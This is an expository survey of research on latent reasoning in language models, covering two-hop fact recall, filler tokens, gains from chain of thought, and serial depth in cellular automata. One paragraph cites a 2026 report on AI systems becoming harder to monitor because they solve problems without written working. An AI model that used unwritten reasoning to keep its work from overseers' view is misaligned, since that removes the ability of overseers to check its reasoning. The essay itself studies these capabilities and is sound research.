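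Models sometimes answer two-hop questions correctly without any sign of the first hop. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the model's final output step to vectors from earlier layers to see which words they would produce. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was given an English word and produced the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite showed up clearly in earlier layers, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director never showed up. The method can miss information stored in another form, but Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that models answered directly more often on tasks where adding roughly the same vector to every input leads to the answer, so a model that has learned that vector doesn't need the director's name.

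### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers can rule out memorized answers by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 married couples and a birthplace for one spouse in each, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned GPT-4o and three smaller models on all of these facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written steps. They tested the models on the two-hop question for the other 243 couples.

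The models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the first hop, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. Even the probability they assigned to the correct answer was about the same as for a random answer from the test set, in the two models where the researchers could measure it.

Balesni and colleagues point out that if storage order were the only problem, the models should have scored around 50%, much better than they did, because with facts spread evenly over the layers, the first would sit below the second about half the time. They also tried to force the right order in the 8B Llama 3 model by training the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, but the two-hop score stayed at chance. This staged training also damaged the model's recall of single facts, which confounds the result, but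 it still counts against the simplest version of the storage explanation.

Models did succeed when only one of the facts was new. Balesni and colleagues taught the Llama model facts that linked invented people to real things by preference or origin, for instance that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala. They then asked questions that combined a new fact with an older one, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Over 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing down the first hop, or roughly 30% of those for which it knew both facts. No document had linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so this is good evidence that language models can reason latently over two separately learned facts.

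Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one old fact made such a difference. They suspected that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it is trained on the marriage and to use "Hay" as an input when it is trained on the birthplace, and that nothing in training makes the two forms match.

### Practice with the second fact

Three studies from 2026 trained small networks from scratch, so the researchers knew everything the networks had seen. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. They split the people into two groups whose friends and enemies all came from the same group. People in the exposed group also appeared in extra text, most of which combined two facts, such as the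 birthday of someone's friend. The others appeared only in plain biographies. Afterwards, the researchers fine-tuned the network on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on everyone else. For the smallest network, with 124 million parameters, the results included:

| Extra text about the exposed group | Two hops, exposed group | Two hops, other group | One fact, other group |
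|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts in a database format | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Combined facts in prose, friend named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Combined facts in prose, friend not named | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Combined facts in a database format, friend not named | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| All three kinds of combined text, plus a database version that named the friend | 76% | 1% | 82% |

In the first row, the network recalled 97% of single facts but almost never combined two. Adding text that left out the friend's name, as the test questions did, raised the score only for the exposed group. Adding text that spelled out the friend's name did not raise the score by itself. Without the extra text, networks of up to 774 million parameters did no better, and no network learned to answer three-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the networks learned associations tied to particular people from the extra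 text instead of a general method, and that exposure to combined facts is necessary for latent reasoning.

That conclusion seems too strong, since Nadia had never appeared in a combined fact either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, help to explain the difference. They trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities. It saw all of the facts singly. For 95% of them, it also saw two-hop examples that used them, and the other 5% never appeared in any combination. In the table, "practised" facts are those that appeared in two-hop training examples:

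| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Not practised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance | 97% |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance | 84% |

The network needed two-hop training examples only for the second fact. When it learns the single fact that Lennon's wife is Ono, the name "Lennon" enters at the first layer, and the lower layers look up his wife. By layer 5, the vector already encodes Ono, so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers turn "Imagine" into Lennon, so the upper layers have to look up his wife from an internal vector. They learn to do this only from two-hop examples that use this fact second.

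Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear map from the middle of the network to its last layer. A linear map can only rescale and add up the numbers in a vector. The map reproduced the last layer almost perfectly from layer 5 onward for single facts, but it fitted much worse at layer 5 for two-hop questions, so the upper layers were still doing computation that a linear map could not capture.

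This fits the other experiments too. Nadia's favourite language was a new fact for the first hop, but the model learned the facts about Scala in ordinary pretraining, where it may often have used them for the second hop. In Karmim and colleagues' unexposed group, nobody had ever served as the bridge between two facts, and the same was true of the couples that Balesni and colleagues held back for testing.

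Zhang and colleagues largely repaired the failure by making layers 5 to 8 reuse the weights of layers 1 to 4. What the lower layers learn about Lennon is then also available in the upper layers. The basic looped network still runs only eight layers in sequence, so the gain can't come from extra depth. On sentences drawn from the Wikidata database, the looped network scored 79% when only the second fact was unpractised and 66% when both were. A second network design did somewhat worse, scoring 54% on the made-up facts when both were unpractised.

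Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, closed the gap by changing the training data rather than the network. They used the same kind of task, with 200 entities and an ordinary eight-layer transformer. They included each single fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder, which moved the relation to the position it has as the second step of a two-hop question. On questions that combined facts it had never seen together, the network went from answering almost none correctly to answering all of them correctly.

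The network failed when the researchers gave only the unpractised facts in the new format. It also failed when they gave every fact in that format but removed all the two-hop examples. It seems to need the examples to learn the second step, and the shared format to apply that step to other facts. Venuto and Venuto note that their result covers two hops, artificial data and a small network, and that this exact format may not transfer to ordinary language.

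A network may pass a test of this kind without taking two steps. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained networks on single facts and on the trivial task of repeating each bridge entity. On simple data, this produced nearly perfect two-hop answers, even in a one-layer model that just averages its input. Such a model can't look up Lennon and then his wife, but the training had associated each starting item directly with the final answer. Accuracy declined as the number of relations grew from one to nine. When Venuto and Venuto tried the same method on their more complicated data, it produced no two-hop ability.

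### Facts in the prompt

Models have trouble with two-hop questions even when both facts are in the prompt. Where a model stores its facts does not matter in this case, because attention can fetch them from the prompt at any layer. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) told three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that A is the father of B and B is the father of C. The models could then name A's grandchild. When the researchers added an unrelated family of three, the models chose between the two grandchildren at random.

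To find out why, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five such chains. For about the first 400 training steps, it learned to choose one of the five end points at random. Some time after step 800, it abruptly became almost perfect. In the first layer of the trained network, each item receives information about the name that comes before it in its fact. The second layer uses the question to find the bridge entity, and the third uses the bridge entity to find the answer. This method takes *k* + 1 layers for *k* hops, so a 32-layer model would have far more layers than it needs for two hops. A few steps of fine-tuning also stopped the larger models from guessing, so depth had not been their problem either.

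Models acquire this skill slowly from general pretraining. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text. The test prompt listed three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of one person in the second group. Guessing scores 33.3%. Almost every model stayed within five points of that, although all were at least 99% accurate when the prompt included the birth year directly. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it solved one question in four and guessed the rest. With 500 tokens of unrelated text in between, most of that advantage disappeared.

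Allen-Zhu recommends putting two-hop examples into the training data early, and argues that skills missing after pretraining are hard to add later. Guo and colleagues report a quick repair, which suggests that the two-hop skill may not be so hard to add. However, their models had trained on more text than Allen-Zhu's and may have been closer to having the skill already.

### Larger models and filler tokens

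The largest commercial models have done much better than one might expect from these experiments. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60% of a set of two-hop questions about real facts, and 34% of three-hop questions, without written reasoning. A typical two-hop question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (radon, because he died at 86). The facts in each question are unrelated, so a memorized answer is unlikely, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

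| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model in the test was at or near chance on four hops. Newer models were not always better, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. The choice of facts also made a large difference. On better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% and Gemini fell to 53%.

The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. The test suppressed it by supplying the beginning of the response along with 20 solved examples, and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. The scores are too high if the service sometimes left the reasoning out of what it returned, or too low if the odd format made the model less accurate. Opus 4's scores don't have this problem, and it scored about three times as high as GPT-4 on two-hop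 questions.

The table's scores for Opus 4 and Gemini were measured with *filler tokens*, text without useful content added after the question, in this case a count from 1 to 300. The filler raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. It raised Opus 4's from 17% to 31% and from 5% to 7%. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

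Like the blank tokens discussed earlier, the filler lets the model do more work in parallel but adds no serial steps. Perhaps some of the extra positions complete a lookup that fails elsewhere, or the model can spread out work that would otherwise have to fit in the same vectors. Either way, Gemini's existing depth was enough to answer many of the questions it missed without filler.

Recalling facts one after another is still harder for models than recalling them in parallel. They were better at adding up several remembered numbers than at chaining the same number of facts. But models can complete a chain of four steps in one pass. When the prompt included a table for every hop and repeated both the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. That task requires only exact word matching, not recall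 from the weights.

### Depth, storage or training exposure

Training exposure is the best-supported explanation for failures on two-hop questions. Venuto and Venuto kept the number of layers fixed and turned almost complete failure into success by changing only the training data. No experiment here shows a network that had enough practice with the second fact and still failed for lack of layers.

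Exposure seems to affect where a model stores a fact. A fact that the model has used only to answer direct questions is stored in layers where only direct questions can reach it. Practice using the fact as a second hop adds a copy in later layers. When the model writes out the bridge entity, "John Lennon", the layers that already hold the second fact can process it, so one copy of each fact is enough. This would explain why writing out the steps helped GPT-4o so much on questions that need only two lookups.

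The evidence for this account comes mainly from small networks and artificial facts. Nobody outside the companies can check which facts appeared as second steps in the training data for GPT-4o or Gemini, so the claim that exposure explains their scores is an inference. It fits the contrast between countries and years. It also fits the size of the improvement since GPT-4, which is hard to attribute to depth if single-pass depth has grown as slowly as Sheffield and colleagues found.

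Each further hop in a chain needs its facts to be available at a still later layer, and a network eventually runs out of layers. The near-chance scores on four hops could be an early sign of that limit. They could also reflect too little training data, since the data needed to learn latent chains grows exponentially with the number of hops, according to work that Karmim and colleagues cite. Distinguishing these explanations would require training networks of different depths on enough longer chains to see whether the shallower ones fail at fewer hops.

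## How much written reasoning adds, by type of question

Writing out the first hop helps models a great deal with two-hop questions, but on many other questions written reasoning makes almost no difference. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers presented at conferences in 2024. Only three types of task showed large average gains:

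| Type of task | Average gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding a shortest path | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | 0.7 points |

Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. Written reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but by little or nothing on commonsense questions, such as where on a river you can hold a cup upright to fill it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

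To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. If 48 people is a 20% overestimate, for example, the plan is to solve 1.2 × people = 48, and carrying it out gives 40. The models wrote their plans as short programs or logical formulas, then either answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to a conventional solver such as a Python interpreter. On many datasets, having a plan did not account for most of the gain. Working through the plan in writing helped more, and the solver usually did best. Written steps therefore seem to have helped mainly by keeping track of intermediate results.

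This pattern is roughly what we would expect if serial steps were the bottleneck, but a grade-school word problem takes only a handful of operations, and these models had dozens of layers. Written reasoning also uses much more total computation than a direct answer, and Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation.

The pattern may also depend on how a model was trained. Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning gave almost no benefit on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens. Its scores on the LSAT and on graduate-level science questions rose steadily as they raised that number from 512 to 3,600. The trend was weaker on MMLU, which they attribute to that test's focus on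 knowledge. They compared short reasoning with long reasoning, not with direct answers, so the two LSAT results don't strictly conflict. But a task that gained little from written steps in 2024 may gain more once models have practised reasoning at length.

### Mathematics problems answered at once

Newer models can solve many math problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 mostly easy competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Greenblatt avoided better-known problem sets because Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80% to 90% of those problems. It did no better on the easy ones than on the hard ones, which suggests that it had memorized the answers.

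Greenblatt also expressed the results as a *50% time horizon*. This is the time a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. The method fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a problem, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For Opus 4.5, the horizon is about 3.5 minutes. With each problem given five times in the prompt, it solved about half of those rated at three to four minutes.

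The main weakness is that nobody timed people solving the problems. Instead, Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a US competition for strong high-school students. If every estimate were twice the real time, the true horizon would be under two minutes. A uniform error like that wouldn't affect comparisons between models, but an uneven one might, for example if Opus 4.5 underestimated the times for problems it finds easy.

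Even accurate times would not measure serial depth. One problem rated at three to four minutes is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. Another problem with the same rating is to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. Opus 4.5 got this one wrong, even though the nine possible first digits can be checked in parallel (eight of them work). A person would probably check them one by one, which takes longer.

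The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes much stronger results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Without written working, Astra solved problems rated as taking strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Astra's looped layers alone probably don't explain such a large improvement, given OpenAI's estimate of the model's depth.

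### Filler text and repeated problems

The filler text that helped recent models with two-hop questions also helps them with mathematics. Models gained this ability fairly recently. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler could match chain of thought on certain tasks, but noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to benefit measurably in Greenblatt's tests. Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to about 51% on the competition problems, and the gain was similar whether the extra text was a count to 300, a row of dots, Latin placeholder text or more copies of the problem.

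The effect was larger on randomly generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, although it varied a lot between models:

| Model | No extra text | Problem given ten times | Count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
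| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |

Repeating the problem was more reliable than counting, which made Gemini 3 Pro much worse.

One of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems shows what extra positions can and can't do:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The sign // means divide and round down. Five of the six operations form a chain, with the results −805, −27, 1,836, −1,901 and 2,034. The sixth, 77 − −56, can happen at any time before the last step. Filler can't shorten the chain, but one position can compute 77 − −56 while others compute different parts of 35 × 23. Each can leave its result in its own vector, where later positions can read it in the next layer. Without the filler, the few positions after the problem would have to do all the work.

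Repeating the problem may also help because every position in the second copy has access to the whole problem. In the first copy, the network processes "77" without any information about the rest of the expression.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) provides some direct evidence that models use filler positions to compute. It examined DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on fact retrieval, numerical tasks and text manipulation. Attention carried information from the question through the filler to the answer. Replacing the stored vectors at the filler positions with those from another example made the model give that example's answer. DeepSeek V3 gained little or nothing from filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, so a model may be able to use filler on some tasks but not others.

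Filler adds total computation but not serial steps, so it gives a rough way to separate their effects. On the competition problems, written reasoning raised Opus 4.5's score by about 45 percentage points, while filler raised it by about 6. Longer filler did not help further. The score was 51.5% with a count to 1,000 and 50.2% with a count to 3,000. So more parallel computation, at least in this form, provides only a small part of the benefit of written reasoning. A model trained more on using filler might do better.

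### One longer chain or a vote among shorter ones

Another way to separate the effects of total computation and serial steps is to compare one long chain with a vote among shorter chains that use the same total number of tokens. Voting works only when the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If the right answer comes up 20% of the time and a single wrong answer comes up 30% of the time, adding votes makes the right answer less likely to win.

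Aggarwal and Welleck found that voting was almost always worse than one longer chain with the same total number of tokens. Voting still did better than a single short chain, in some cases by more than 10%. On the 2025 AIME, one version of their model solved 12.3% of problems with about 1,000 tokens and 22.5% with a larger token budget.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, also favour longer chains, but their evidence is weaker. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. To make the model reason for longer, they blocked its attempts to stop and added the word "Wait". This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The score levelled off after six blocked attempts, and blocking too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

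Voting among up to 64 answers never matched the score from longer chains of reasoning, but the votes came from the original model, before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone had raised the score from 26.7% to 50.0% (8 problems to 15), so the comparison mixes the effect of longer chains with the effect of training.

When Muennighoff and colleagues tried parallel methods on the fine-tuned model, one did better than longer chains. It explored 16 lines of reasoning, used a second model to score the steps, and took a vote. But the long chains were at a disadvantage, because the model reached its length limit before finishing 12 of the 30 problems. The token count also left out the scoring model's computation.

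*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reports that longer chains gave limited benefits in several reasoning models and recommends a vote that favours shorter solutions. Each answer's score is the number of votes for it divided by the logarithm of the length of its solutions. An answer with five votes and solutions of 1,000 tokens scores 0.72, so it beats one with six votes and solutions of 10,000 tokens, which scores 0.65. On AIME problems, this method did significantly better than an ordinary vote among 16 solutions.

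Liu and colleagues cite both *L1* and *s1* as practical evidence that some problems need serial computation. The comparison in *L1* is better evidence, because it used the same number of tokens for both methods. But even there, longer chains may do better for reasons other than serial computation. Aggarwal and Welleck give the example of a model asked to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. In 512 tokens, the model completed nearly all the dependent steps, correctly reducing the problem to the square root of 104,976 + 186,624, but then got the sum wrong by 100,000. With 3,600 tokens, it found the right answer, 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction were also about twice as frequent in the model's long chains as in its short ones, so part of the advantage probably comes from catching mistakes.

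### Other reasons why writing helps

Written text can help a model recall facts, as it does on two-hop questions, and it may do the same in mathematics. When a model writes "isosceles trapezoid" and then the formula for its area, every later position can attend to the formula. The gain here comes from better access to what the model has stored, and the problem may need very few steps.

Training also affects how much written reasoning adds. Textbooks and websites usually show the working for hard problems, and developers train reasoning models to write long solutions, so a model may have had little practice at answering such problems directly. A poor direct score can therefore be a misleading measure of what a network can compute. The networks that learned four-digit multiplication only after practising with written steps could then do it without them. Training also changes how much a model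 gets out of each token. Aggarwal and Welleck's model averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests with about 720 tokens per answer, while an ordinary model of the same size averaged 41.0% with about 750, so the extra five points did not come from more serial steps.

The length of a model's reasoning does not show how many steps a question requires. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled solutions until one came in under a length limit, and found that accuracy tended to be higher when the limit was tighter. They suspect that the model started on the right track in the short solutions, while the long ones included false starts and backtracking.

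A gain from written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a problem is serial. Stronger evidence would be a gain that appears mainly on the deeper of two tasks that require similar knowledge and total work. Li and colleagues' comparison of shuffled cups with addition modulo 7 came fairly close to this. Competition problems and exam questions don't come in such pairs, so researchers can't use this method to separate the effect of depth on their scores from the effects of recall, practice and error correction.

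## Simulations that may have no shortcut

Simulations sometimes come in pairs that differ only in depth. Both systems follow equally simple rules and take the same work to run step by step, but we can compute a later state of one without running all the steps before it, and apparently can't do so for the other. In 1985, the physicist Stephen Wolfram called a system *computationally irreducible* if no method finds its state after *n* steps with much less work than running it for *n* steps. Wolfram conjectured that such systems are common in nature, and developed the idea in the 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*.

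The standard examples are *cellular automata*, rows or grids of cells that all update at once by a rule that depends only on nearby cells. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible settings, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

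### Rule 90 and Rule 110

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes the other rule about as briefly. A 0 changes to 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 changes to 0 if both its neighbours are 1. From a single 1, the two rules give:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 00001 |
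| 1 | 000101000 | 00011 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 00111 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 01101 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 11111 |

Rule 90 draws Pascal's triangle, with each odd number replaced by 1 and each even number by 0. Row 4 of the triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, which becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 in every second cell. If the starting row contains several 1s, each draws its own triangle, and overlapping 1s cancel in pairs. The cell at position *i* after *n* steps is therefore

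the sum over *k* from 0 to *n* of C(*n*, *k*) × *x*ᵢ₋ₙ₊₂ₖ, reduced to 0 if even and 1 if odd

where *x* is the starting row and C(*n*, *k*) is the binomial coefficient, the entry at place *k* in row *n* of the triangle. Nobody has to compute these huge numbers, because C(*n*, *k*) is odd exactly when *n* has a 1 in every binary place where *k* does. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000, with six 1s, so only 2⁶ = 64 of the coefficients are odd. Each cell after 1,000 steps depends on just 64 starting cells, and it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. After 1,024 steps it depends on two. Since parity is in TC0, a constant-depth circuit can predict Rule 90 however many steps ahead the question asks.

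No such formula works for Rule 110, because its starting 1s affect one another. Patterns travel across a repeating background and collide, and Cook used the collisions to make Rule 110 imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. His original construction seemed to need exponential time, so a million steps of Rule 110 might have imitated only about 20 steps of the Turing machine, and the result did not show that prediction is hard to parallelize. In 2006, Neary and Woods showed that polynomial time is enough, which makes predicting Rule 110 P-complete. Imitating *t* steps of a Turing machine takes on the order of *t*² log *t* steps of Rule 110, by the figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007).

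Liu and colleagues go further and wrongly infer that a prediction has to simulate every step in sequence because Rule 110 can imitate any computer. P-completeness suggests that no method needs only a power of log *n* rounds, but it doesn't rule out one that needs √*n* rounds. Small shortcuts do exist. The values of eight cells eight steps later depend on 24 starting cells, so a table with 2²⁴, or about 17 million, rows lets a machine jump eight steps at a time. For a run of *n* steps, a table with *n*³ rows allows jumps of log₂ *n* steps.

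The theorem also assumes that the starting row can be anything, including a row built to encode a computer. It doesn't cover the case where the starting row is always a single 1 and only *n* varies.

### Attempts at a definition

Wolfram's definition leaves "much less work" vague, and the obvious ways to tighten it fail. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, considered requiring every method to pass through the same states as the system. This is too strict, because a program could avoid those states by computing a slightly altered version of each one and correcting only the last. Requiring only that no program be faster is too loose, since a method would no longer have to follow the system's path.

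Under Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition, a function *f* is irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* must produce, along the way and in order, data from which a second program can quickly work out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on. "Quickly" means in much less time than the fastest step-by-step simulation spends on an average step. They proved that no program can compute an irreducible *f* more than a constant factor faster than that simulation.

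They did not prove that any particular system meets the definition. Their candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110, the powers of 2 in decimal, the factorials and the prime numbers. Some of these look doubtful. The powers of 2 have a shortcut, since ten squarings lead from 2 to 2¹⁰²⁴ and skip nearly all the powers in between. The primes have one too, because mathematicians can count the primes below a number without listing them, and so can find the millionth prime without finding every earlier one. Rule 110 still had no proof when Zwirn returned to the subject in *Explaining Emergence* (2023). Whether a system meets the definition may also depend on how someone represents the problem, according to work cited in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013).

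This definition counts the steps of a Turing machine, which measure total work, not depth. Factorials are on the list even though, as the section on multiplication explained, a constant-depth circuit can multiply the numbers from 1 to *n*. Proving that a system is irreducible in this sense would therefore not show that a network needs many layers to predict it.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

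Liu and colleagues apply similar ideas to machine learning. Their *Serial Scaling Hypothesis* is that progress on many important problems requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. All four claims assume that NC is smaller than P.

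The argument for moving bodies relies on a 1982 design by Fredkin and Toffoli for a computer made of billiard balls that bounce off walls and one another. A shallow circuit that could always predict the balls' positions could also predict the computer's output. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain physical errors in generated video. A model that tracks every object can compute the next frame with little work, but if it loses track of a ball behind a wall, it has to simulate all the motion since the ball was last in view.

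Researchers have constructed decision-making environments in which computing even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial. This is a stronger kind of result than most in the field, because approximation is the usual way around a hardness theorem, but it doesn't show that ordinary environments have this property.

The paper's main new theorem concerns *diffusion models*, which generate an image or text by starting from random noise and running a network many times in sequence, sometimes hundreds of times, to remove it. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network is in TC0 and the answer has a fixed size, the model can reliably solve only problems in TC0, no matter how many steps it takes. The proof uses an earlier result that after *T* steps the model's output differs from its ideal output by an amount of order *d*/*T*, where *d* reflects the complexity of the answer. If *d*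 is fixed, a fixed number of steps brings the output close enough to the ideal, and running a constant-depth network a fixed number of times is still a constant-depth computation.

Results from diffusion models fit the theorem. Image quality stops improving at around 300 steps, and one language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. But the proof assumes that the network has learned to remove noise well, and a network trained for a different objective might use its repeated passes for serial work. The theorem also doesn't cover problems whose answers get longer as the problem gets larger. For example, a diffusion model that generates a long video frame by frame gets serial steps from the sequence of frames.

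### From hard problems to school mathematics

The claim about mathematics is the weakest of the four. Liu and colleagues point out that the solution to a grade-school word problem forms a graph in which each operation uses earlier results. Evaluating such graphs is P-complete in general, and from this they conclude that even simple mathematical questions are serial.

Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 20 pencils, gives away three quarters of them and divides the rest equally among six classes. The steps give 240, 60 and 10, and each step after the first needs the previous result. But P-completeness concerns graphs that grow without limit, and problems in GSM8K, the test that Liu and colleagues cite, take only two to eight steps. Because eight steps is the maximum, the depth is constant and the theorem does not apply to them.

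The general problem is also hard because its graphs can feed one intermediate result into many later operations, whose results can be reused in the same way. This rarely happens in school problems. In the pencil problem, each result is used once, so the whole solution is a single formula, (12 × 20) × ¼ ÷ 6. Parallel methods can evaluate a formula in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of its length, even if the formula is one long chain of operations.

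Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments describe only the worst case, and they call for experiments that vary serial and parallel computation separately on real tasks. Until someone does this for a given task, a P-completeness proof shows that some instances probably require many serial steps, but not that the instances people ask about do.

### Asking a coarser question

People who want a prediction seldom need every detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) looked for simpler automata that describe Wolfram's 256 rules on a larger scale. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single symbol. The replacement is a valid *coarse-graining* only if running the original for *N* steps and then summarizing it always gives the same result as summarizing it first and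 then running the simpler automaton for one step.

Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. But if we replace each block of three cells with a single cell that is 1 when all three are 1, and 0 otherwise, then three steps of Rule 146 correspond to one step of Rule 128. Under Rule 128, a cell is 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1 on the previous step. After *t* steps, a cell is therefore 1 exactly when all 2*t* + 1 cells centred on it started as 1. This means a single AND gate with 2,001 block values as inputs can predict a block's value after 3,000 steps of Rule 146.

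This shortcut answers a rather uninteresting question, because the answer is nearly always "not all 1s". In a random starting row, one block in eight is all 1s, and after three steps only one in 512 is. Rule 184 is a better example. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) treats it as a model of traffic, in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Replacing each pair of cells with the number of cars in it gives an automaton that shows where the jams are but not which cars are in them. Its three symbols roughly represent empty road, moving traffic and jams.

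Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right swapped, 0 and 1 swapped, or both. Larger blocks might work for those too. However, many of the 240 rules were already simple, and a coarse-graining is not always easier to predict than the original. For example, grouping Rule 110's cells into blocks of six gives an automaton with 63 symbols instead of 64, which keeps all of Rule 110's long-term behaviour.

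Israeli and Goldenfeld found an easy coarse-graining for only one elementary rule that is known to imitate any computer, Rule 110. This rule never produces the sequence 01010, so the answer to whether that sequence will appear in a given block later on is always no. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this example trivial. Their work shows that some questions about a hard system can be easy to answer, but not how often those questions are useful. However, they required the coarse version to be exactly right for every starting row. A forecaster who accepts occasional errors has many more simplifications to choose from.

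### Networks that predict several steps ahead

Two studies trained small transformers to predict automata without writing down the steps in between. Each network saw ten successive rows of 20 cells from an unknown rule and had to predict a later row. The rules looked two cells in each direction, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, and none of the test rules appeared in training. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, measured the share of correct cells, while *Beyond Memorization* (2025) counted only rows that were entirely correct:

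| Steps ahead | Correct cells, 4 layers | Correct rows, 4 layers | Layers needed when also trained on the rows in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 4 |
| 3 | Under 75% | Under 25% | 7 |
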